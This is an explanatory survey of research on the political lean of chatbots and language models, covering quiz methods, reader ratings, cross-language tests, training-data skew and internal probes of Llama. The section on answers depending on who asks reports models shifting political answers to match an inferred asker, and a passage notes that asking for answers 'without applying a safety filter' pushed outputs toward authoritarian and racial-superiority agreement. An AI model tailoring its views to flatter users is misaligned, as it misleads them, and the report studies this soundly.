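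## Which way do current models lean, and how much of the lean comes from the test?

Researchers who put political questions to chatbots usually find that the answers lean left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found the same with three questionnaires and six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. One questionnaire had 1,540 questions from the Pew polls that Santurkar and colleagues used. Each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of these questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 that divided the parties most.

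How far a model appears to lean depends heavily on the test. A 30-word limit, a remark about the user's politics or a switch from English to another language can each change the result. In the American tests, models usually still lean somewhat left after such changes, but often less than in the best-known results. Evidence from other countries is more limited and less consistent.

### The Political Compass Test

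Many studies of chatbot politics use the Political Compass Test, the online quiz from which Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan took their two axes. It dates from 2001 and has 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It is a forced-choice test, with no neutral option and no room to explain. The website converts the answers into an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

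The website doesn't publish its scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 random sets of answers and recording the scores. They found that 18 statements affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one, about monopolies, affects neither. Nobody has calibrated the centre of the compass against actual public opinion, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a model agrees with the average voter in any country.

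The wording of the statements could also distort the result. Törnberg and Schimmel classified all 62 and found that agreement counts as right-wing on 36 and left-wing on only 20, while six have no clear political direction. A respondent that tends to agree with any statement will therefore score further to the right. Models still score on the left, so this tendency can't explain their lean. The order of the options matters too. According to Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction, a model that always picked the first option would score more than four points from the centre on the social axis.

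In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that forced choices are a poor guide to what a model writes when it can answer freely. A test that demands a single letter may produce an answer that no ordinary user would receive, because few people ask a chatbot to pick one of four options on capital punishment. They ask what the arguments are or want help with an essay, and the model can then present both sides, qualify its answer or decline to choose.

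### One quiz asked 300 ways

Debevc and colleagues tested how much the compass scores depend on the way researchers give the quiz. They used eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, and varied things such as the language (14 in all), the wording of the instructions, the order of the options and whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers. For each model, they drew 300 combinations and averaged the results. They also recorded the probability the model gave to each of the four answers, which removes the randomness of a single reply.

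Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average. The choice of language typically moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale, which is enough to change the ranking of two similar models but small compared with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's average economic score of −2.73.

A score near zero is harder to interpret, because random answers also average out near the centre. To distinguish moderate views from random answers, the researchers counted how many answers leaned left on economic statements and libertarian on social ones. For the smallest Gemma model, the figure was 50% on both, which is what random answering would produce. For the largest, it was 71% and 70%. The small model looked centrist only because its answers had no consistent relation to the statements, and larger models look more left-wing partly because they can respond consistently to what the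 statements say.

The largest Gemma model also shows how a compass score can hide a lean. When the researchers told it to answer as a centrist, its answers became milder, but most stayed on the same side. On economic statements, the share of answers using one of the two "strongly" options fell from 61% to 21%, while the share pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%. On social statements, the share pointing libertarian barely changed.

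In an English-language test, Debevc and colleagues had models write a free answer and then choose the option that matched it. If forced choices created the lean, this should have moved the scores toward the centre. The scores were instead slightly further left and more libertarian than with direct multiple choice, by 0.65 and 0.72 points, although differences of this size could be due to chance. With Qwen's reasoning mode switched on, the differences grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points. Only 12 prompt combinations per model matched across the two methods, so these figures are rough, and the models still had to pick an option at the end. However, the results provide no evidence that free writing removes the lean.

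Small changes in wording sometimes had larger effects than the choice of language. One version of the instructions told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In the free-answer test, this version moved the social scores of all 12 model variants toward the authoritarian end, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. Agreement with a statement about racial superiority rose by more than one step on the four-step scale.

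### How American readers rate the answers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people to judge what models write, rather than giving the models questionnaires. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Americans then compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which model had written which, and rated their slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, or about 18 each.

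On 18 of the 30 questions, people rated nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans perceived a stronger slant. Raters put OpenAI's models furthest left, followed by those of xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, promotes its Grok models as free of bias. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was about four times that of Google's. The average scores of Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

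In one answer, an Alibaba model wrote that the United States should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers rated it as left-leaning.

The Democrats' ratings are the strongest part of the evidence, because Democrats had no obvious reason to fault answers that favoured their own side. If only Republicans had perceived a slant, their ratings might have reflected distrust of technology companies. Perceived slant is still different from unfairness. Hall points out that an answer can be accurate without seeming neutral, or the reverse. The team tried to limit this problem by choosing questions about competing values, which facts alone can't settle. The results also reflect what Americans in 2025 regarded as the middle, and British or Indian readers would probably rate the answers differently.

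Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also found that language models are bad at predicting whether people will see another model's answer as biased. This is a problem for tests that use LLM judges, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Those judges apply a written definition of bias, so they can follow it correctly and still pass answers that readers of both parties would call slanted.

### The Washington Post test and its replication

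In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked several chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer gave the left-leaning argument, the right-leaning one or both. GPT-5.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, gave only the left-leaning argument 80% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning argument 43% of the time and both arguments the other 57%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but gave left-leaning ones more often. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

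The *Post* had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level and without using the first person. An independent replication tested two of the models and removed these conditions step by step. The table gives the share of answers that contained only the left-leaning argument.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43.3% |
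| Replication with the *Post*'s instructions | about 80% | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the *Post*'s instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. The *Post* counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would reject it. The replication kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. On those questions, GPT-5.5 presented both sides 81.1% of the time.

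The thirty-word limit leaves little room for two arguments, so the *Post*'s figure mainly reflects which one a model keeps when it has to drop the other. This fits Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's finding about which arguments remain in short replies, but the figure is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT gives one-sided answers in ordinary use. Other parts of the instructions had unexpected effects. Telling the model not to give "the essay" a title seemed to matter more than the reading level, perhaps because essays usually argue for one side, though the difference was within the margin of error.

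Since an answer can mention both sides and still favour one, the replication rescored the answers to the non-fringe questions by stricter standards. By this measure, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side, and 21.1% gave the right-leaning arguments no real consideration. Claude showed a leftward preference in 29.5% of its answers, but considered the right-leaning arguments in all of them.

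Another score covered the whole answer, including the quality of the evidence, the hedges and the final recommendation. On this score, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5% were solidly left. Of Claude's answers, 81.1% expressed no partisan preference, 15.8% were centre-left and none were further left.

These scores come from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, made by the same companies as the models they judged, and the replication's author was openly critical of the *Post*'s conclusions. However, the author checked samples by hand and published the code and data. The exact percentages need independent confirmation, but the general result is plausible because it partly supports both the *Post* and its critic. Most of the one-sidedness the *Post* reported disappeared under more ordinary conditions, but a mild preference for the left remained, mainly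 in GPT-5.5.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

People often give different answers to different interviewers, an effect survey researchers have studied for decades. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that language models do something similar. A sycophantic model's score on a political questionnaire may partly reflect its guess about who would send it.

To test this, they selected the 500 Pew questions with the largest gaps between Democrats and Republicans and added the Political Compass Test and 25 questions from another Pew quiz. They put each question to the six models under six conditions that differed only in the introduction. One had no introduction. In two others, the asker began "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question" or the same sentence with "conservative Republican". In the remaining three, the asker was introduced as a researcher at the Center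 for American Progress, a progressive think tank; a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation; or a university researcher who audits AI. The experiment and the initial tests together produced 30,990 responses.

| Who asks | Pew questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| University researcher | Within 5 points of the figure above |
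| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When a conservative Republican was asking, all six models gave answers closer to Republicans' than to Democrats' on most of the questions. On the Political Compass Test, which Törnberg and Schimmel scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.26 to +0.73. GPT-4o was the only model to stay on the left, at −0.50.

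The progressive introduction had about an eighth as much effect as the conservative one. Törnberg and Schimmel measured the shifts with the Wasserstein distance, the measure Santurkar and colleagues used, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On average, the models moved 0.081 closer to Republicans for the conservative asker and 0.010 closer to Democrats for the progressive one.

The direction of this asymmetry is more certain than its size, because all six models show it but the ratio depends on the measure. Counted in questions, the shift was 28 to 62 percentage points for the conservative and 10 to 17 for the progressive, a ratio of around three. A statistical model based only on the distance from Democrats gives a ratio of 13. When the researchers repeated the runs and averaged them, the leftward shift by that measure was zero, so a ratio would not have meant much.

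The asymmetry may be a ceiling effect, since a model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has much more room to move right than left. The models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80) and least to the left for the progressive one (−0.79). Törnberg and Schimmel argue that fixed ideology would produce the opposite pattern, with the most left-wing models shifting least for a conservative asker. This argument is weaker than the main result because it rests on six models and because the default score enters both quantities in each correlation, which can produce a pattern like this by itself.

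#### What the model thinks the asker wants

Törnberg and Schimmel then directly asked the models to name, for each of the 30 most partisan questions, the answer that "the person asking this question wants to hear" before giving their own. With no introduction, the models named the answer more typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one more typical of Republicans 11% of the time. The first figure rose to 87% with the progressive asker and fell to 19% with the conservative one.

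In 94% of 353 descriptions of the unnamed asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and most pointed to the multiple-choice format as the clue. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models give left-leaning answers because they predict that such a person wants them.

These results may also mean that the models assumed the asker wants to hear whatever the models themselves regard as correct. Asked to place the unnamed asker on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), they gave an average of 3.9, almost exactly the middle. Yet they expected the asker to want the Democratic answer three times out of four, which would be odd for a centrist. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's stated reasons can differ from what drives its answers.

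The models could also have treated the introductions as instructions. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can be read as a request for a conservative Republican's view, and a model that gave one would be following an instruction rather than flattering the user. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift. The think-tank introductions are harder to read that way, because a Heritage Foundation researcher studying policy attitudes hasn't asked for conservative answers. Those introductions produced a weaker version of the same asymmetry.

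A smaller experiment suggests that the default lean is more than a response to academics. The researchers introduced the asker as a student doing civics homework, an ordinary American or a retiree. On average, the student introduction barely changed the answers, and the other two moved them away from Democrats by about 0.03. Introducing the asker as a conservative Republican moved them by 0.47 on the same questions. Users who say nothing about their politics will therefore probably get answers close to the default.

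Törnberg and Schimmel write that the left lean is real under the usual test conditions, but that they can't say whether it would disappear under a truly neutral prompt, since any wording may hint at who is asking. They conclude that a single score mixes a model's own tendency with its response to an imagined user, so researchers should vary who appears to be asking and report both. The study covers only American politics, and its Pew data date from 2017 to 2021.

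These results and OpenAI's finding that emotionally charged liberal questions pulled its models further from objectivity than conservative ones did can both be true, because the two tests measure different things. OpenAI measured how far an answer ended up from neutral, while Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far it moved. A model that starts on the left passes through the middle as it follows a conservative user to the right, so it can move a long way and still finish closer to neutral than it would with a liberal user. How much a model learns about its users in practice, for instance through ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, therefore matters a good deal.

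### Sweden and Denmark

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 107 political proposals before the Swedish election of September 2026. The proposals, such as adopting the euro or lowering the age of criminal responsibility, came mostly from popular websites that match voters with parties. The researchers combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, including essays, speeches and social media posts. Each prompt came in a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. Each model received all 24,717 prompts in Swedish.

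The tasks come from IssueBench, which Röttger and colleagues built from real user requests as an alternative to questionnaires. In the American version of the test, all the models leaned toward the Democratic Party's positions, so the American lean appears in free writing as well as in forced choices.

The Swedish results were less clear. All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, the main centre-left party, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. Grok 4.3 was almost equally close to the Social Democrats and the Moderates, the centre-right party of the prime minister at the time.

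The distances between models and parties are hard to interpret. Bruinsma and colleagues scored each model on a scale from −2 (wholly against a proposal) to +2 (wholly in favour), but parties could only score −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that always wrote balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, and the "closest" party would be the one that answered least emphatically. GPT is close to this case, since most of its texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals.

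Grok differed from the others mainly on migration, crime and gender.

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and school staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow the deportation of people with dual citizenship | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

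The last two rows are the most informative. On average, the five models other than Grok favoured both a third legal gender and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act, positions that few Swedish politicians would combine. These models seem to argue for whatever proposal they receive. The prompts may have encouraged this, since the researchers' own example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. In the neutral version, no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. Grok's answers on the two gender proposals are consistently conservative. It opposed one and strongly supported the other, so a habit of agreeing can't explain its answers.

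In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects Grok's answers with Musk's stated wish to bring the model closer to his own views, but the study can't establish the cause. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports that Grok was the only one of seven chatbots whose results on political quizzes had changed noticeably. A change in Grok may explain why American readers rated xAI's models as strongly left-leaning in 2025 while Grok 4.3 sounded conservative on Swedish migration policy a year later, although the studies behind these two findings also differ in language, topics and method.

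A single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified all the Swedish texts, and the researchers published before they had finished checking its classifications against those of human readers. They also sent each prompt without any earlier conversation that might have revealed something about the user.

In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave several models a newspaper's forced-choice candidate quiz from the 2022 general election. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), all the models scored at the centre or to the left of it. This matches the American pattern, but Röttger and colleagues criticised this kind of test.

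### The language of the prompt

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, tested whether a model stays equally neutral when users write in different languages. They studied 11 models from the United States, Canada, China, France and South Korea, in 16 languages and on 14 topics. On each topic and in each language, every model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral, about 74,000 in all. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the passages for and against apart, then used it to find where the neutral ones fell between the two, which they call the neutral point.

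The method needs no outside definition of left and right because each model supplies its own two extremes. It therefore shows only whether "neutral" text stays in the same place between the model's own arguments for and against, not whether the model leans left in Thai or right in Greek.

Language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic differences in the neutral point, and the choice of model for only 12%. On democracy, for example, neutral passages in Arabic were closest to the case for democratic governance, and those in Japanese were closest to the case against it. No language leaned the same way on every topic. The researchers found no detectable link between these leanings and the values that speakers of each language express in the World Values Survey, although 16 languages are too few to rule one out.

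These percentages cover only the systematic part of the variation, which was 12% of the total. The other 88% came from differences among prompts within the same model, language and topic, and repeating the test with the randomness turned off did not reduce that share. So the wording of a request mattered far more than either its language or the model. Part of the language effect may also come from wording, because the researchers used only one translation of each phrase.

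Amayuelas and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash compare 12,318 pairs of passages for and against the same position, in a version of Anthropic's even-handedness test. It judged 14.5% of the pairs uneven. All 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. Between 60% and 75% of pairs on these topics were even-handed, compared with more than 82% on each of the other topics. The share of uneven pairs ranged from 31% for Cohere's Aya Expanse to 0.4% for Gemini 3 Flash itself, so the weakness on these topics is slight for some models.

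Other judges gave different totals but identified the same problem topics. On a smaller set of pairs, 86% to 97% counted as even-handed, depending on the judge. The researchers did not check these verdicts against those of human readers.

When the judge found a pair uneven, the passage in favour was the better one 11.5 times as often as the passage against. On the three worst topics, arguing in favour meant supporting gender policies, migration flows and environmental policies, which are mostly liberal positions in American politics. But the models also argued better for than against across all 14 topics combined, which include national identity and defence operations, and they refused requests to argue against something nearly three times as often as requests to argue for it. Part of the gap may therefore come from a general reluctance to write against things. That reluctance would affect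 every topic, though, so it does not explain why the failures cluster on gender, immigration and climate change.

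## How much of the tilt is already there before alignment training?

Finished chatbots usually lean somewhat left on American political tests. They could acquire this lean in pre-training, when a base model learns to predict text, or in the alignment training that follows. Outsiders can't check this for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because the developers keep their training data private, so researchers study open models. Their results suggest that a weak left lean often exists before alignment training, and that the political content of the alignment data can be more one-sided. Nobody has measured how much of a finished model's tilt comes from each stage.

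### The political content of training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) examined the text used to train three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these models because their training data barely overlap, so a skew that appears in all three can't come from one shared dataset. OLMo 3 was the only model whose alignment training data they could also study.

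Pre-training datasets are too large to read in full, so the researchers drew random samples. They took 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, OLMo 3's main dataset, and 200,000 from each of the other datasets. The exception was a set of about 255,000 preference examples, which they processed whole. They excluded collections of code and mathematics, and any text that wasn't in English.

Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. They were instructed to consider partisan vocabulary (such as "death tax" or "corporate welfare"), the positions a text took, and what it emphasised or omitted. If one model labelled a document left or right and the other labelled it neutral, the left or right label was used. If one chose left and the other chose right, Gemma's label was used.

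| Dataset | Stage | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| OLMo 3 example answers | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
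| OLMo 3 preference data | DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

About 95% of the pre-training documents were neutral, and most of those had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The alignment data contained about half as much partisan text, but that text was far more one-sided. Of the partisan documents in OLMo 3's example answers, 86% leaned left, compared with 64% in its pre-training data, Dolma 3.

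Left-leaning and right-leaning documents shared many subjects, including the federal government, climate and relations with China. In most of the datasets, each side also had subjects of its own. Racial and LGBTQ minorities, renewable energy and affordable housing came up more on the left, while markets, taxes, Christianity and gun laws came up more on the right. Some common topics in the example answers centred on words like "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respectful", so part of the skew may come from examples meant to make a chatbot polite and harmless, which the classifier counted as left-leaning.

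### How classifier errors affect the ratios

On 2,923 American news articles that human annotators had already rated, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and it often labelled the missed left-leaning articles neutral. If it makes the same errors on web pages, the missed documents would make the reported skew too small, and correcting for them alone would raise each ratio by about a quarter.

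False alarms are harder to assess. The classifier gave a partisan label to 14% of the neutral news articles. The rate is probably much lower for recipes and sports reports, but neutral documents are so common that if the classifier mislabelled just 1% of those in Dolma 3, the mistakes would make up about a sixth of all the partisan documents it found there. They would distort the ratio if they fell more on one side than the other. Ceron and colleagues also tested the classifier on 145 documents from the training data, where it found 81% of the left-leaning and 89% of the right-leaning ones. This sample contained no neutral documents, so it can't be used to measure the false alarm rate.

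Another check used the source of each page instead of its wording. Among pages from 94 large American news outlets, between 80% and 86% came from outlets that lean left. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) counted as left-leaning, so a dataset with the same number of pages from each outlet would have produced nearly the same figure. The check supports the direction of the skew among news sites but doesn't cover blogs or forums.

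The classifier's errors are unlikely to explain ratios of 4 or 6 in the alignment data. For the pre-training data, the direction of the tilt is more certain than the exact ratio.

### What a correlation over eight issues can show

A skewed dataset doesn't prove that a model shares the skew. To compare the two, the researchers scored both on eight policy issues. For the data, GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. With S supporting and O opposing documents, the score is

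(S − O) / (S + O)

which runs from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in favour). For the models, the researchers used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, with many variations in wording, and its answers produced a score on the same scale.

The following counts are for RefinedWeb, the dataset behind Falcon 2.

| Policy | Support | Oppose | Score | Left-wing position |
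|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger welfare state | 658 | 310 | +0.36 | Support |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | +0.21 | Support |
| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | +0.59 | Support |
| Liberal society (minority rights, gender equality) | 2,044 | 641 | +0.52 | Support |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | Oppose |
| Free-market economics | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | Oppose |
| Spending cuts | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | Oppose |
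| Restricting migration | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | Oppose |

All eight scores are on the left, though the one for migration is only barely so. Across seven model-dataset pairings, the correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.88, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

Falcon 2's correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb on these eight issues shows mainly that the model and the data both lean left. It gives little evidence that the model reproduces the data's opinions issue by issue. A model that took the left-wing position on all eight with equal firmness, scoring +0.5 on the first four and −0.5 on the others, would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, even though its scores would not reflect which issues RefinedWeb is firm or divided on.

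It also can't show which data a model learned from. The scores for RefinedWeb and The Pile have a correlation of 0.997, so Falcon 2 would match The Pile about as well, even though it wasn't trained on that dataset. Any other cause of a general left lean would produce a similar match.

With only eight data points, the correlations are also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia gave so many unusable answers that its correlation was only 0.66, with an interval that includes zero. Five of the seven pairings involve versions of OLMo 3, so the correlations behind the average are far from independent. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not as proof that changing the data would change the model.

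Comparing the stages of OLMo 3 is more informative. The base model already leaned the same way as the finished model on all eight issues, though on two of them the lean was too weak to distinguish from zero. This is consistent with the earlier finding that base models' survey answers look almost random once researchers shuffle the options, because a lean of this size can be real and still go undetected in a test with fewer questions.

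### Training on partisan text

Experiments that change a model's training text can test whether that text causes a tilt. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pre-training of two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text. Three came from news outlets on the left, centre and right. The other three came from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit forums. The researchers filtered out likely hate speech because they wanted to study the effect of ordinary partisan text.

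They placed the models on the Political Compass before and after. RoBERTa only fills in missing words, so they had it complete "I ... with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote short replies, which another model classified.

The models generally shifted towards the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift took RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis, towards the libertarian end, after training on left-leaning Reddit forums. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. News text had the larger average effect on the economic axis, at 0.90 points against 0.61 for Reddit.

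Feng and colleagues found that more partisan text and more passes through it did not make RoBERTa extreme. The model stayed near the centre on economic questions and never approached either end of the social axis. They also split the text at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and most models ended up further from the centre after training on the later part. The partisan versions of RoBERTa also differed in how well they detected hate speech and misinformation.

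The experiment shows that partisan pre-training text can cause a lean, which a correlation can't establish. However, it used concentrated partisan text, whereas such text makes up only about 5% of the pre-training data that Ceron and colleagues sampled. RoBERTa and GPT-2 are also very small by current standards, and many of the shifts were no bigger than those caused by changing the quiz's language on newer models.

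### How easily later training overrides a base model

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that ordinary fine-tuning can quickly change a base model's original lean, although the small shifts might suggest otherwise. They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on one of two popular datasets, WildChat (real conversations with GPT-3.5) or Alpaca (machine-written instructions and answers), and tracked the models' answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion.

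In a small Llama model, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a pro-immigration answer by 15 points and barely changed the probability of a neutral one. The stances in the datasets probably explain the difference. Although nobody compiled either dataset to teach political views, about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca supported the position in question.

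Preference training then changed the models' stances very little. In the two preference datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used, the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same stance and differed mainly in style. The same may be true of OLMo 3's preference data. If both answers in most pairs leaned left, a ratio of 4.46 would have little effect, because DPO learns from the difference between the two answers.

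OLMo 3's example answers are a more likely source of tilt, since fine-tuning trains a model to imitate them directly. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of examples that favour one party. They built training sets from 200 survey questions on which the most common answers of Democrats and Republicans differed, varying the Democratic share from 0% to 100%. They trained three base models on these sets, using five combinations of fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. On questions covered in training, all five combinations generally made the models more one-sided than the data. Models that reasoned before answering stayed closer to the proportions in the data.

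Fine-tuning also removed an existing preference more fully than DPO did in tests on a Llama model. Another round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought the model back to equal agreement with both parties, while a balanced round of DPO left most of the preference in place. These training sets consisted entirely of opinion questions, whereas less than 3% of OLMo 3's example answers are partisan, so the amplification in a real chatbot could be much weaker.

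*Value Drifts* and the party experiment both suggest that the choice of fine-tuning data can outweigh a weak lean from pre-training. This fits with earlier, mostly American studies, summarised in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), in which models trained to follow instructions tend to lean further left than their base models.

### Reward models inherit values from their base models

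Some differences between base models are more persistent. A reward model, which scores answers during alignment training, usually starts out as a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the reward model keeps the values of the model it came from.

They measured agency versus communion, a distinction from psychology, rather than left versus right. Agency covers individual goals and achievement, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", while communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

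The researchers gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every possible one-token answer. They compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, using 54 versions of the question. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. An earlier comparison used two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preferences. The Llama-based one gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based one to variations of "Love".

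The researchers tested whether preference data would erase the difference by training reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In a second dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs or more were enough to reduce it substantially. The same amount didn't close the gap between either model and one based on Alibaba's Qwen.

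These training runs began with versions of Llama and Gemma that had already been trained to follow instructions, so the runs alone can't show that the difference came from pre-training. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that the original base models gave to the same words, and found the same difference. This is good evidence that a value difference can arise in pre-training and survive later training on identical preferences.

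Partisan tilt may not behave the same way. On a second word list, based on moral themes, the differences between models match party differences poorly. In answers about the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. In American research on these themes, liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each model family therefore combines themes associated with liberals and conservatives. A study of partisan tilt would need to repeat the experiment with political statements, on which preference data might have a stronger or weaker effect.

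### A partisan direction inside Llama

Researchers can also look for partisanship in a model's internal calculations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each of which represents a piece of text as 4,096 numbers, called a hidden state. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) fed the aligned version 190,491 tweets by sitting members of the US Congress and trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the resulting hidden states. The probe learned a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers so that the weighted sum was high for Republican tweets and low for Democratic ones. The weights define a direction, and a text's position along it is its partisan score.

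At layer 18, the probe gives a random Republican tweet a higher score than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model to name the author's party, it was right for only 64% of the tweets, so the model's hidden states contain more information about party than its answers do.

Even a model with no partisan lean would probably have such a direction, because predicting text requires learning how tweets by Republicans and by Democrats are each likely to continue.

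In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) then compared the aligned model with its base model. Both received 84 unfinished sentences on contested policies, history, science and everyday subjects such as cooking a steak. Tam calculated their partisan scores with the same probe.

| Partisan scores for 84 prompts | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
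| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The range of scores shrank by more than a factor of four. One sentence, about the conservative Heritage Foundation, produced the base model's highest score, so it strongly affects that model's range. The standard deviation, which depends less on a single extreme value, still fell by more than a factor of three.

The generated text also changed after alignment. The base model wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people", a conservative position, and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", a progressive one. The aligned model described the health care proposal and summarised arguments about abortion. In this small sample, the base model expressed opinions but did not consistently favour one party.

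Tam also broke the layer-18 hidden states down into 32,768 possible features, of which 64 are active at a time. Tam read the tweets that most activated these features and identified five features related to policy or partisan argument, including attacks on Joe Biden and progressive advocacy on voting rights. These five were occasionally active in the base model but inactive on all 84 prompts in the aligned model.

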